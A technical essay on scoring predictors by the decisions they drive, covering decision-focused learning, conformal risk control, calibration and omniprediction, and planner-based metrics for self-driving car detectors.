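A small prediction error can have a larger decision loss than a big one. In an example from *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a driver chooses between two routes, one of which always costs 1. Suppose the other will cost 0.9. If the prediction for it is 1.1, the error is only 0.2, but the driver takes the wrong route and loses 0.1. If the prediction is 0.1, the error is 0.8, but the driver takes the right route and loses nothing.

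The same property makes the loss hard to train on. Most small changes in a prediction leave the plan unchanged, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the plan switches. Standard training methods follow the slope of the loss, which here is usually zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute called SPO+. They prove that, given full knowledge of the data distribution, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Travel times may come close to meeting this condition, but the harms of a detector's mistakes do not, because they are usually tiny and occasionally enormous.

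In their shortest-path experiments, a linear model trained on SPO+ made better decisions than a random forest, which is much more flexible, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. Liu's tutorial explains when to expect such gains. If no available model can fit the data well, some errors are unavoidable, and decision-focused training moves them to where they do not change the decision. If an available model is correct, ordinary training on prediction error can learn faster, because the decision loss discards much of the information in the data.

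El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, provide a guarantee for this loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent samples, every model in the chosen class satisfies

true average loss ≤ measured average loss + 2ω√(2D ln(nm²)/n) + ω√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here m is the number of plans the optimiser might choose (the corner points of the set of allowed plans), D measures how rich the class of models is, and ω is the largest possible gap between the cost of the worst plan and that of the best. The bound holds however the engineers trained the model, and it limits the cost of bad decisions directly. But both margins are proportional to ω, so if that gap becomes 100 times as large, the margins become 100 times as wide.

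The bound also assumes that the set of allowed plans is fixed and known, and that the total cost is linear in the predicted quantities. Liu points out that statistical guarantees exist for only a small part of the problems to which people apply decision-focused learning. Uncertainty about which plans are allowed is particularly difficult, because a plan that is feasible for the average case may be infeasible in many actual cases. A self-driving car has this problem because a pedestrian's position determines which paths the planner may take, and a path that avoids the pedestrian's average predicted position could still hit them. Liu also cites counterexamples from inventory planning, in which no single predicted value leads to the best decision and the optimiser needs a whole distribution.

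### Choosing a setting so that the expected loss stays below a target

Conformal risk control adjusts a single setting, λ, without changing the trained model. Higher values of λ are more cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues demonstrate the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp. Raising λ lowers the probability above which the software marks a pixel, so it misses less of the polyp but marks more healthy tissue. The loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that the software misses.

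The user names a target α for the expected loss and collects n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. With B as the largest possible loss, the procedure picks the lowest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × measured average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the next case being as bad as possible. The expected loss on that case is then at most α, whatever the model and data distribution. This guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The loss must also never rise as λ increases, and it must be no higher than α at the most cautious setting.

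With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10 percent, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target. The theorem allows this because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, its guarantee averages over draws of the calibration data as well as over new cases. So a hospital that calibrates its software once has no assurance that its average loss will be below 10 percent.

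A loss that measures harm may violate the requirement that the loss never rise with caution. A more cautious detector misses fewer pedestrians but makes the car brake for more shadows, so total harm may fall at first and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original procedure can fail almost completely for such losses, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. A designer can meet the requirement by counting only misses, but then the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

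Several papers from 2026 address this restriction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the expected loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples, provided that the samples are independent and some setting has zero loss. This excess can be large for small samples. For losses between 0 and 1, with 1,000 calibration examples and 101 candidate settings, it can be about 0.075 against a target of 0.10. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar rate, √(ln m/n) for m candidate settings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that many practical losses have no setting to adjust, and moves λ to the rule that chooses actions. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes the original procedure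 less conservative by using the permitted loss that the procedure leaves unused, but it still relies on a known loss for every action.

The average loss can also be below the target while the loss for one group is far above it. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, sorted polyp images into three groups by polyp size and applied the standard procedure with a target of 0.10. The average loss was 0.083, but in the worst group it was 0.249. The two groups with larger polyps were above the target, but their images were too rare to affect the overall average much.

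The proposed remedy is to put severity into the loss. The weighted loss gave very large polyps, which appear in 5 percent of images, 65 percent of the total weight. The worst group's loss fell to 0.117 and the overall average to 0.033. But each image in that group now counted 0.65/0.05 = 13 times, so B, the upper bound on the loss, rose from 1 to about 13. With 400 calibration images, the term B/(n + 1) alone took up almost a third of the permitted loss. On a set of street scenes, the same method produced outlines that covered on average almost seven times the true area, compared with about three times for the standard procedure. Calibrating each group separately raised that figure to about 50, because some groups had too few examples. The weighted method was therefore a reasonable compromise, but it guarantees only the weighted average loss, not the loss in each group.

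### How many samples severe harms require

The factor B is small in these image tests and enormous when one mistake can kill someone. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples needed to measure an average loss to within t, with a chance of failure of at most δ:

n ≥ B² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Largest possible loss B | Independent samples |
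|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 |
| 50 | 95 million |
| 10,000 | 3.8 trillion |

At one sample per second, collecting 3.8 trillion samples would take about 120,000 years. Dividing all the costs by 10,000 to bring them back between 0 and 1 doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because the allowed error shrinks by the same factor.

Conformal risk control needs fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over possible calibration sets. B/(n + 1) must still be below the target α, so with B = 10,000 and α = 0.01 the method needs about a million calibration examples, even if none of them shows any loss.

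Bounds that use the variance can do much better than Hoeffding's, which allows for the worst case, where half of all losses are 0 and half are B. Bernstein's inequality, another classical result, replaces the requirement with

n ≥ (2σ² + 2Bt/3) ln(2/δ) / t²

where σ² is the variance of the loss. Suppose that a mistake costing 10,000 units happens once in 10,000 objects and that everything else costs almost nothing. The variance is then about 10,000, and the requirement falls from 3.8 trillion to 1.5 billion. If the severe mistake happens once in 100 million objects, the variance is about 1 and 5.2 million samples are enough. Variance-based bounds therefore help most when nearly all losses are close together and the large ones are extremely rare.

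The figure of 5.2 million depends on knowing the variance, which here amounts to knowing how rare the severe mistake is, and that is usually what is in dispute. Testers can instead estimate the variance from the sample, but if the sample contains no severe mistakes, the variance will look tiny. Versions of the bound that use an estimated variance account for this with a larger term in B.

A better formula cannot remove the problem, because detectors with different expected harm can produce identical test results. Suppose one detector never makes the severe mistake and another makes it an average of once per million objects. In a test on 100,000 objects, the second has a 90 percent chance of making no severe mistake, in which case its results can be identical to the first's. Yet their expected harm differs by 0.01 units per object, and over a billion objects the second would cause about 1,000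 severe accidents. To rule out a rate of one in a million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, testers need about 6.9 million independent objects without a single severe mistake.

Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by concentrating on dangerous situations. If all severe mistakes involve objects in the car's path, and 1 percent of objects are there, about 69,000 tests on those objects give the same assurance as 6.9 million on all objects. But the testers must know which situations are dangerous and how common they are. Before the crash in Tempe, they would have had to include a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

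## The view that a predictor should give probabilities and leave costs to its users

Elkan advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, when choosing an action. Taken further, this means that a predictor's developers supply the probabilities and the people who act on them supply the costs. A detector built this way needs no retraining when a fleet lowers its top speed. Philosophers of science argued over the same division of labour in the 1950s, when they debated what scientists should report.

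### Belt buckles, polio vaccine and pet monkeys

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

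Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which itself requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His main example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A physician may want the vaccine for a child and a veterinarian for a pet monkey. Suppose the probability of contamination is 0.1 percent, and that using a bad batch is 100,000 times as bad as discarding a good one for the physician but only 100 times as bad for the veterinarian. By the threshold rule, the physician should discard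 the batch because the probability is above about 0.001 percent, and the veterinarian should use it because the probability is below about 1 percent. If the scientist reports the probability, both can make the right choice. Simply accepting or rejecting the hypothesis gives one of them the wrong answer, and always applying the strictest standard is wrong for everyone with less at stake.

Jeffrey admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest, but answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. The objection matters in practice for a learned component, because someone must decide whether its stated probabilities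 are accurate enough to use. If the true probability is 1 percent and the component reports 0.1 percent, the error doesn't affect a user who acts only when the probability reaches 50 percent, but it misleads one whose threshold is 0.5 percent.

### Values in the labels

Values can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows this with research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and they counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not readily agree on how to classify the growths,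 so they decided by majority vote.

Classing borderline growths as harmless could make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while classing them as cancer could impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because livers from the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning. Douglas finds a similar choice in how scientists extrapolate to low doses. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1 percent increase in cancer, so it could not settle whether there is a safe dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

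Learned components can have this problem because they are trained on labels. Suppose 1,000 slides include 100 clear tumours and 50 borderline growths. A predictor will give an average probability of 15 percent if the developers label the borderline growths as tumours and 10 percent if they do not, and in either case it can be perfectly calibrated against its labels. Its users see only the probabilities, so they cannot correct for how the developers labelled the borderline growths.

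Later philosophers have extended the argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's version is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. These arguments show that a reported probability is not free of values, but they do not show that a component should report a yes or no instead, because that answer depends on the same labelling choices and also on a threshold.

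### Why most predictors have no ranking apart from their use

Even with undisputed labels, a developer who can release only one model must choose which. The choice between two models is easy when one gives information at least as useful as the other's for every decision problem. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information meets this standard relative to another exactly when the second can be produced by adding noise to the first, where "noise" includes discarding detail. For example, a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree is at least as useful as the same thermometer rounded to whole degrees, whatever the reading is for.

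Most pairs of predictors do not stand in this relation. Suppose two models each examine the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease:

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| Model B | 95 | 5 | 500 |

Someone could try to imitate B by randomly flagging some of the patients A cleared. To reach 500 false alarms, they would have to flag 300 of the 700 healthy patients in that group, or 43 percent. At that rate, they would find only about 9 of the 20 cases A missed, for a total of 89 compared with B's 95. Imitating A by randomly removing B's flags works even less well. Cutting the false alarms from 500 to 200 means removing 60 percent of the flags, which leaves only 38 of the 95 cases B found. No other way of adding noise turns either model into the other, so by the theorem, A is better for some decisions and B for others.

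Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit to find out which model suits which decision. It depends on the probability p at which a user would act, for example by ordering a biopsy. With TP for the number of cases found, FP for the number of false alarms and n for the number of patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The factor p/(1 − p) converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 2 percent probability of disease accepts 49 unnecessary biopsies to find one case, so each false alarm counts as 1/49 of a case. A doctor who would wait until the probability is 10 percent accepts only nine. Per 1,000 patients, the results are:

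| | p = 2 percent | p = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Model B | 84.8 | 39.4 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 81.6 | 0 |

Model B is better at 2 percent and model A at 10 percent, and the ranking changes at 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. At 2 percent, model A is worse than ordering a biopsy for everyone. Judged by error rate alone, model A (22 percent) would be better than model B (50.5 percent) for every user.

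Models A and B give only yes-or-no answers. If a model gives probabilities, an analyst can count every patient above p as flagged and repeat the calculation for each value of p. Probabilities therefore let each user choose a threshold, but one model may still be better for cautious users and another for the rest, so a developer choosing between them has to know something about the users.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

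If predictions are calibrated, a user who treats them as true probabilities does at least as well as they would with any other rule based on the predictions alone. But calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a predictor that always gives the overall frequency is also calibrated. In the Swedish trial, a program that gave every woman the overall cancer rate of 0.8 percent would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to recall.

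A miscalibrated predictor can be better for everyone than a calibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50 percent chance. Another correctly forecasts 0 or 100 percent on 99 percent of days, and on the rest gives 49 percent when the true frequency is 51 percent, or the reverse. The second is slightly miscalibrated, but no user would do worse with it than with the first. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the largest advantage that one predictor has over another across all decisions, with the stakes scaled to a common size. A developer can use this measure to see how much some user could lose from the choice of model, but two models can each have an advantage over the other on different decisions.

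### Decision calibration

Calibration becomes much harder with many classes. A skin classifier might give a list of probabilities for seven conditions. Full calibration requires that, among all lesions with the same list, the conditions occur in exactly those proportions. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replaces full calibration with a weaker condition called decision calibration, which concerns only differences between predicted and actual proportions that could affect a decision.

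Let δ be a clinic's rule for choosing a treatment from the predicted probabilities p̂(X). The clinic can calculate the average loss it should expect if the probabilities are true, by imagining that each patient's condition Ŷ is drawn from them. The predictions are decision calibrated if this figure equals the average loss with the real conditions Y:

E[loss(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[loss(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

The equation must hold for every loss function in a chosen set and every rule that would be optimal under one of those functions. Then, for any user whose loss function is in the set, acting as if the probabilities were true is at least as good as using a rule designed for another user's losses, and the user knows the average loss in advance. Knowing it in advance is valuable when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up all its patients.

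Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration approximately for all loss functions with at most K possible actions. Their algorithm searches for the division of predictions into K groups that maximizes the average gap between predictions and outcomes. It then shifts the predictions in each group to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes, but the search is computationally harder. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, and Zhao and colleagues use a smoother approximation in practice.

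They tested it on a standard set of skin images with a network that was about 90 percent accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient, the actual loss was at first generally much greater than the predicted loss, but the two almost matched after recalibration. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, on average over 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, so users mainly gained a better estimate of their losses. None of those loss functions included extreme losses, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes that are 10,000 times as bad as others.

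### Omniprediction

Decision calibration compares different decision rules applied to the same predictions, but a particular user might have done better with a different model. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a single predictor that does about as well as models trained separately for each user. In its medical example, the same prediction of an infection could inform both whether someone should go for a walk and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, and future treatments may bring costs that nobody can foresee.

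A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a set of loss functions and a set H of competing models if, for every loss in the first set,

E[loss(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[loss(h(x), y)] + ε

Here k treats p(x) as the true probability and chooses the best action for the user's loss, which requires no further data. The best model in H may be different for each loss, but p stays the same. Ordinary training followed by recalibration does not provide such a predictor. Gopalan and colleagues show that the best linear classifier can weigh the inputs differently for different cost ratios, and adjusting the output of one classifier cannot recover another.

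Their original guarantee covers convex losses that do not change too abruptly. They obtain it through multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. This approach also required a lot of data. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025), a method from 2023 needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, whereas minimising a single loss takes 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion samples compared with 100. The paper shows that almost all of the extra samples can be avoided for a very broad set of losses.

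This efficiency depends on comparing the predictor with a limited set of models. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that without this limit, serving every user as well as possible is about as hard as learning the true probabilities. Even if those probabilities vary smoothly with ten input features, halving the error can require about 4,000 times as many samples. With a suitably limited set of models, it takes about four times as many, the same as for a single loss. Their method covers all bounded proper losses, meaning losses that are lowest on average when the prediction is the true probability. Any user with bounded costs who acts on the predictions as if they were true has such a loss. The method always gives the same prediction for the same input, whereas earlier methods with this efficiency were randomised. *Omniprediction with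 the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) reports that there are now optimal non-random methods for multicalibration too.

These results assume independent samples from one distribution. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study predictions made one after another, where the outcomes can follow any pattern, and prove that no predictor can then do well on all bounded proper losses. Even with only two simple models to compete against and losses between 0 and 1, some sequence and some loss will make the predictor's expected total loss after T predictions at least T/12 higher than the better model's. This is because a user's action can switch at any threshold, and some threshold will fall exactly where the predictions are weak. For a finite list of bounded losses fixed in advance, a predictor can keep the growth of this excess to √T, so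 the average excess per prediction tends to zero. For all mixable proper losses, a smoother set that includes squared error, it can keep the growth to T^(1/3), which the paper proves is essentially the best possible rate. A developer who can list the users' thresholds in advance can therefore offer a much stronger guarantee than one who promises to serve anyone.

Like the bounds on average loss, all these guarantees scale with the largest possible loss, so an ε of 0.01 becomes 100 units per object if one mistake can cause a loss of 10,000. They are also relative to the competing models, so if none of those models can recognise pedestrians at night, an omnipredictor may not either.

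### Dangerous contexts inside a calibrated average

Suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 image regions a 1 percent probability of containing a pedestrian, and 100 of them do, so the detector is calibrated. But 9,000 of the regions are from daytime images and contain 10 of the pedestrians, while 1,000 are from night images and contain the other 90. If a miss costs 50 units and a false alarm costs 1, the planner should react when the probability is above about 2 percent, so it ignores all 10,000 regions at a cost of 5,000 units. If the detector instead gave probabilities of 0.1 percent for day and 9 percent for night, the planner would react to every night region and none of the day regions. The total cost would be 1,410 units, with 500 from the 10 pedestrians missed by day and 910 from false alarms at night.

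The planner's estimate of its losses can also be wrong. If a miss causes a loss of 50 units by day and 100 at night, the planner will calculate a loss of 5,500 units from ignoring the regions, because it applies a 1 percent chance everywhere. The actual loss is 9,500, because misses are again more frequent where they do more harm. This is the same covariance that separated detectors with equal error rates. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, since they assume that the loss does not depend directly on the input. They also warn that the guarantee holds on average and not for individual patients.

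Supporters can reply that multicalibration was designed for this problem. If day and night are among the groups, the detector must be calibrated in each, and Gopalan and colleagues show that users can then apply different losses to different groups. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual, and *Panprediction* (2025) seeks one predictor for many losses and many groups at once. This is a good answer, but only for contexts that developers thought to include and that the detector has information about. The detector has no information, for example, about whether the supervisor is looking at a phone.

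Testers also need enough data from each small group to check the probabilities. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the planner should react at a probability of about 0.01 percent. Testers would need 20,000 regions from every group to tell a true frequency of 0.005 percent (one pedestrian) from one of 0.05 percent (ten pedestrians). *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures of calibration error that bound the error's effect on any user's decisions and that testers can estimate from relatively few samples. The average effect can still be small when the effect in a rare group is large.

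Users can also allow for the remaining error. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proposes that they act conservatively while making full use of whatever calibration the predictor is guaranteed to have. This doesn't require retraining the model, but a very cautious planner will brake unnecessarily more often.

### What the planner receives, and who sets its costs

The view also requires probabilities to reach whoever makes the decision, and in many systems they don't. Detectors typically pass on only a box and a class, and the German screening software showed radiologists tags and alerts instead of scores. Since software can compute a tag from a score, Blackwell's theorem implies that the score is at least as useful for every decision, provided the recipient can make good use of it. A busy radiologist may not be able to, and a planner can only do so if its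 software is written to handle uncertain inputs.

Supporters can fairly blame this on current designs rather than on the view itself. Engineers can pass on probabilities, but calibrated probabilities for single frames are not enough, because they do not show whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. A planner that acts on tracks needs a calibrated probability, based on several frames, that someone is there, and an estimate of where that person is going.

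Someone must still set the costs. In a car, the "user" is the planner, so the job falls to its engineers, and it is unclear whether anyone can state such costs reliably. The engineers may also set them without noticing. Uber's one-second pause before braking put avoiding false alarms ahead of responding quickly to real emergencies, whether or not anyone had expressed that tradeoff as a ratio. An advantage of leaving costs to the planner is that it can take the car's current speed into account. It can switch from one moment to the next between the earlier thresholds of 2 percent at 45 mph and 6 percent at 25 mph, using the same detector's probabilities.

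## The view that an error should be scored by how it changes the next decision

A planner's output shows which objects matter in a scene, because removing only some of them changes its path. Testers can therefore measure how much a detection error matters by running the planner twice on the same scene, once with the objects that are really there and once with those the detector reported, and scoring the error by how much the two paths differ. They don't have to specify a penalty for every combination of speed, distance and road layout, since the planner already takes these into account.

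### Average precision and the phantom car

The standard score for object detectors is average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each box it predicts, and testers keep the boxes above some threshold. Precision is the share of these boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Testers compute it for each class of object and take the mean.

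A detected box counts as a match if it is close enough to a labelled object, wherever the two are relative to the car. If a detector finds eight of the ten cars in a scene and also reports two phantom cars, its precision and recall are both 80 percent, whether the phantoms are in the lane ahead or in a car park behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector which always reports a phantom directly ahead scores about the same as one which always reports it 30 metres behind, although the first would keep making the car brake and the second would rarely affect it. They concede that if nobody knows what a detector is for, it is hard to justify giving some detections more weight than others.

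The detection score for nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, gives half its weight to mean average precision and half to how accurately the matched boxes capture properties such as position, size and heading. The score still doesn't reflect how much an error matters to driving. When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the list of true objects, the score stayed about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

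### Planning KL-divergence

Their alternative, planning KL-divergence (PKL), became the usual point of comparison for later scores of this kind. The planner is a neural network that receives a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds. For each moment in the next four seconds or so, it gives a probability for every position the car might occupy, on a grid of 0.3-metre cells reaching 60 metres ahead. With o* for the true objects and ô for the detected ones, the score is

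PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x_Δ | o*) ‖ p(x_Δ | ô) )

Here x_Δ is the car's position after Δ seconds, and the sum runs over the values of Δ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P by summing P × log(P/Q) over all positions.

Suppose the car can only continue or stop. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90 percent chance to continuing and a 10 percent chance to stopping. A phantom directly ahead reverses the two figures, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A phantom 30 metres behind leaves the figures unchanged, so the divergence is 0, the same as for a perfect detector.

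The nuScenes data consist of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, labelled twice a second. Philion and colleagues trained the planner on 1.2 million trajectories, using every labelled car in the training scenes as an example of how to drive. The planner therefore imitates human drivers and has no explicit list of penalties. They also assumed that other road users do not react to the car during the few seconds of the forecast.

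PKL penalised removing near and fast vehicles more than removing distant and slow ones, although nobody had programmed it to. In the worst scene for one leading detector, a false detection directly ahead made the planner predict that the car would stop when it should have continued. That detector's best scene contained several falsely detected pedestrians, but they made little difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi looking for its passengers would need to detect pedestrians correctly in that situation.

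Crowd workers judged which of two error patterns in the same scene was more dangerous, and every pair was one on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. Across 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79 percent of the time. This figure covers only disagreements, so it isn't a general measure of accuracy. Some comments suggest that workers misunderstood the task and thought the car was about to crash. At best, the study shows that PKL is closer than the nuScenes score to people's intuitions about danger.

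The choice of score matters most when comparing good detectors. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, rescored all the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mean average precision (mAP) was 0.93 overall, but only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. One score can also improve while the other worsens. In night scenes, one detector's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better), possibly because the planner had fewer objects to deal with.

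Guo and colleagues mostly report the median PKL, to reduce the influence of outliers. This is reasonable for ranking detectors, but the outliers may be the scenes in which someone would get hurt. A detector could have an excellent median if its errors were harmless in 51 percent of scenes, whatever happened in the others. The mean has a different problem. Because log(P/Q) grows without limit as Q approaches zero, PKL has no maximum, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot be used to derive a guarantee from a measured average. The divergence also requires a planner that outputs probabilities. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids it for this reason, since some controllers and datasets contain hardly any randomness.

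### When a change of path is a poor guide to harm

PKL measures how much the car's plan changes, not how dangerous the new plan is. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, found this difference when they tried to make a detector safer by keeping some low-confidence boxes that the software would normally discard. They kept a box if the object would be critical, judging by its distance, direction and time to a possible collision. The median PKL over ten scenes worsened from 22.7 to 27.3 because the planner had to avoid more false detections. But in one scene the change restored a real bus that the detector would otherwise have dropped, and the resulting path looked safer.

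Li and Yang (2023) generalize the objection in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. A car that detects a cone that isn't there may take a long detour, which changes its path a lot but does little harm. Another error may shift the car only slightly to the right, but into a real cone. They therefore look at how the planner values its options as well as which one it chooses. Their planner gives each action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. An error matters to the extent that it changes the comparison between the best action and the alternatives.

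In the main example, a car 2 metres wide is driving along the middle of a road 6 metres wide, and there is a cone somewhere on a line across the road. The cone's position, x, ranges from −3 at the left edge to 3 at the right. Continuing has a utility of −10 if x is between −1 and 1, because the car hits the cone, and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

The cone's true position is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and −2, but the detector places it between −1 and 0. Continuing is better than braking by 5 given the true position but worse by 5 given the detected one, so the car brakes hard for a cone that is not in its way. The error changes the advantage of continuing over braking by −10.

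To separate the part of the error responsible for this, let p(x) and q(x) be the true and detected probability densities, and let ΔU(x) be the utility of continuing minus that of braking. ΔU is −5 in the middle 2 metres and 5 elsewhere. Li and Yang treat functions as vectors, with ⟨f, g⟩ for the integral of f × g and ‖f‖² for ⟨f, f⟩. The planning-critical error is the component of q − p that lies along ΔU:

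planning-critical error = (⟨q − p, ΔU⟩ / ‖ΔU‖²) × ΔU

The remainder is the planning-invariant error, which is perpendicular to ΔU and so doesn't affect the comparison. Here ⟨q − p, ΔU⟩ is −10 and ‖ΔU‖² is 25 × 6 = 150, so the planning-critical error is 1/3 in the middle of the road and −1/3 elsewhere. Its squared size is 2/3, compared with 2 for the whole error, so by this measure one third of the error is planning-critical and two thirds are planning-invariant.

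Suppose the detector had instead placed the cone between 2 and 3, near the opposite edge. The error would have been 5 metres instead of 2, but the car would still have had a clear path, so the whole error would have been planning-invariant. An error can even favour the right action. If the cone is somewhere in the middle 3 metres and the detector narrows this to the middle metre, braking is already the better choice, and the error increases its advantage from 1.7 to 5.

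*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows the same distinction in a controlled experiment with a model that predicts future states for a planner. Adding noise to irrelevant quantities raised the total prediction error from 0.020 to 0.080, and the planner still succeeded in 97 percent of episodes. Noise in the relevant quantities raised the total error to only 0.059, but success fell to 85 percent, so choosing between the two noisy models by total error would have selected the worse one for planning.

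For real driving, Li and Yang compare the best action with every alternative the planner considers and use the largest loss of preference as the score. They used the planner from QCraft, the self-driving company where they worked. In one recorded scene, a phantom vehicle appeared just in front of a slow car that was already braking gently. The planned path hardly changed, so PKL was small, but the braking became about 100 times as abrupt. Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios with real detection errors. Where the scores disagreed, the drivers preferred Li and Yang's score to the nuScenes score in 82 percent of cases and to PKL in 61 percent.

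The method still depends on someone's choice of how bad each outcome is, but that choice is now made in the planner's utility function instead of the detector's loss. If hitting the cone had a utility of −100 instead of −10, the planner should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 5 percent instead of 50, and different errors would be critical.

### Speed lost to phantoms and braking demanded by missed objects

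Testers without access to a planner can score an error by the physical effort any car would need to respond to it. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) do this in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For a phantom, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. For a missed object, they estimate the hardest braking that would have been needed to avoid it, and the sideways acceleration needed to steer around it.

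Let v be the speed at which the car is closing in on an object, R the distance to it and t the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. The car uses up vt of the distance before it starts to brake and must lose the speed v in what remains. The constant deceleration this requires is

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

The formula applies to phantoms and to missed objects moving at a constant speed. A longer version covers missed objects that are accelerating or braking. For a missed object, the score is the highest value of *a* while the detector misses it. For a phantom, the score is the average value of *a* multiplied by the phantom's duration, because unnecessary braking adds up.

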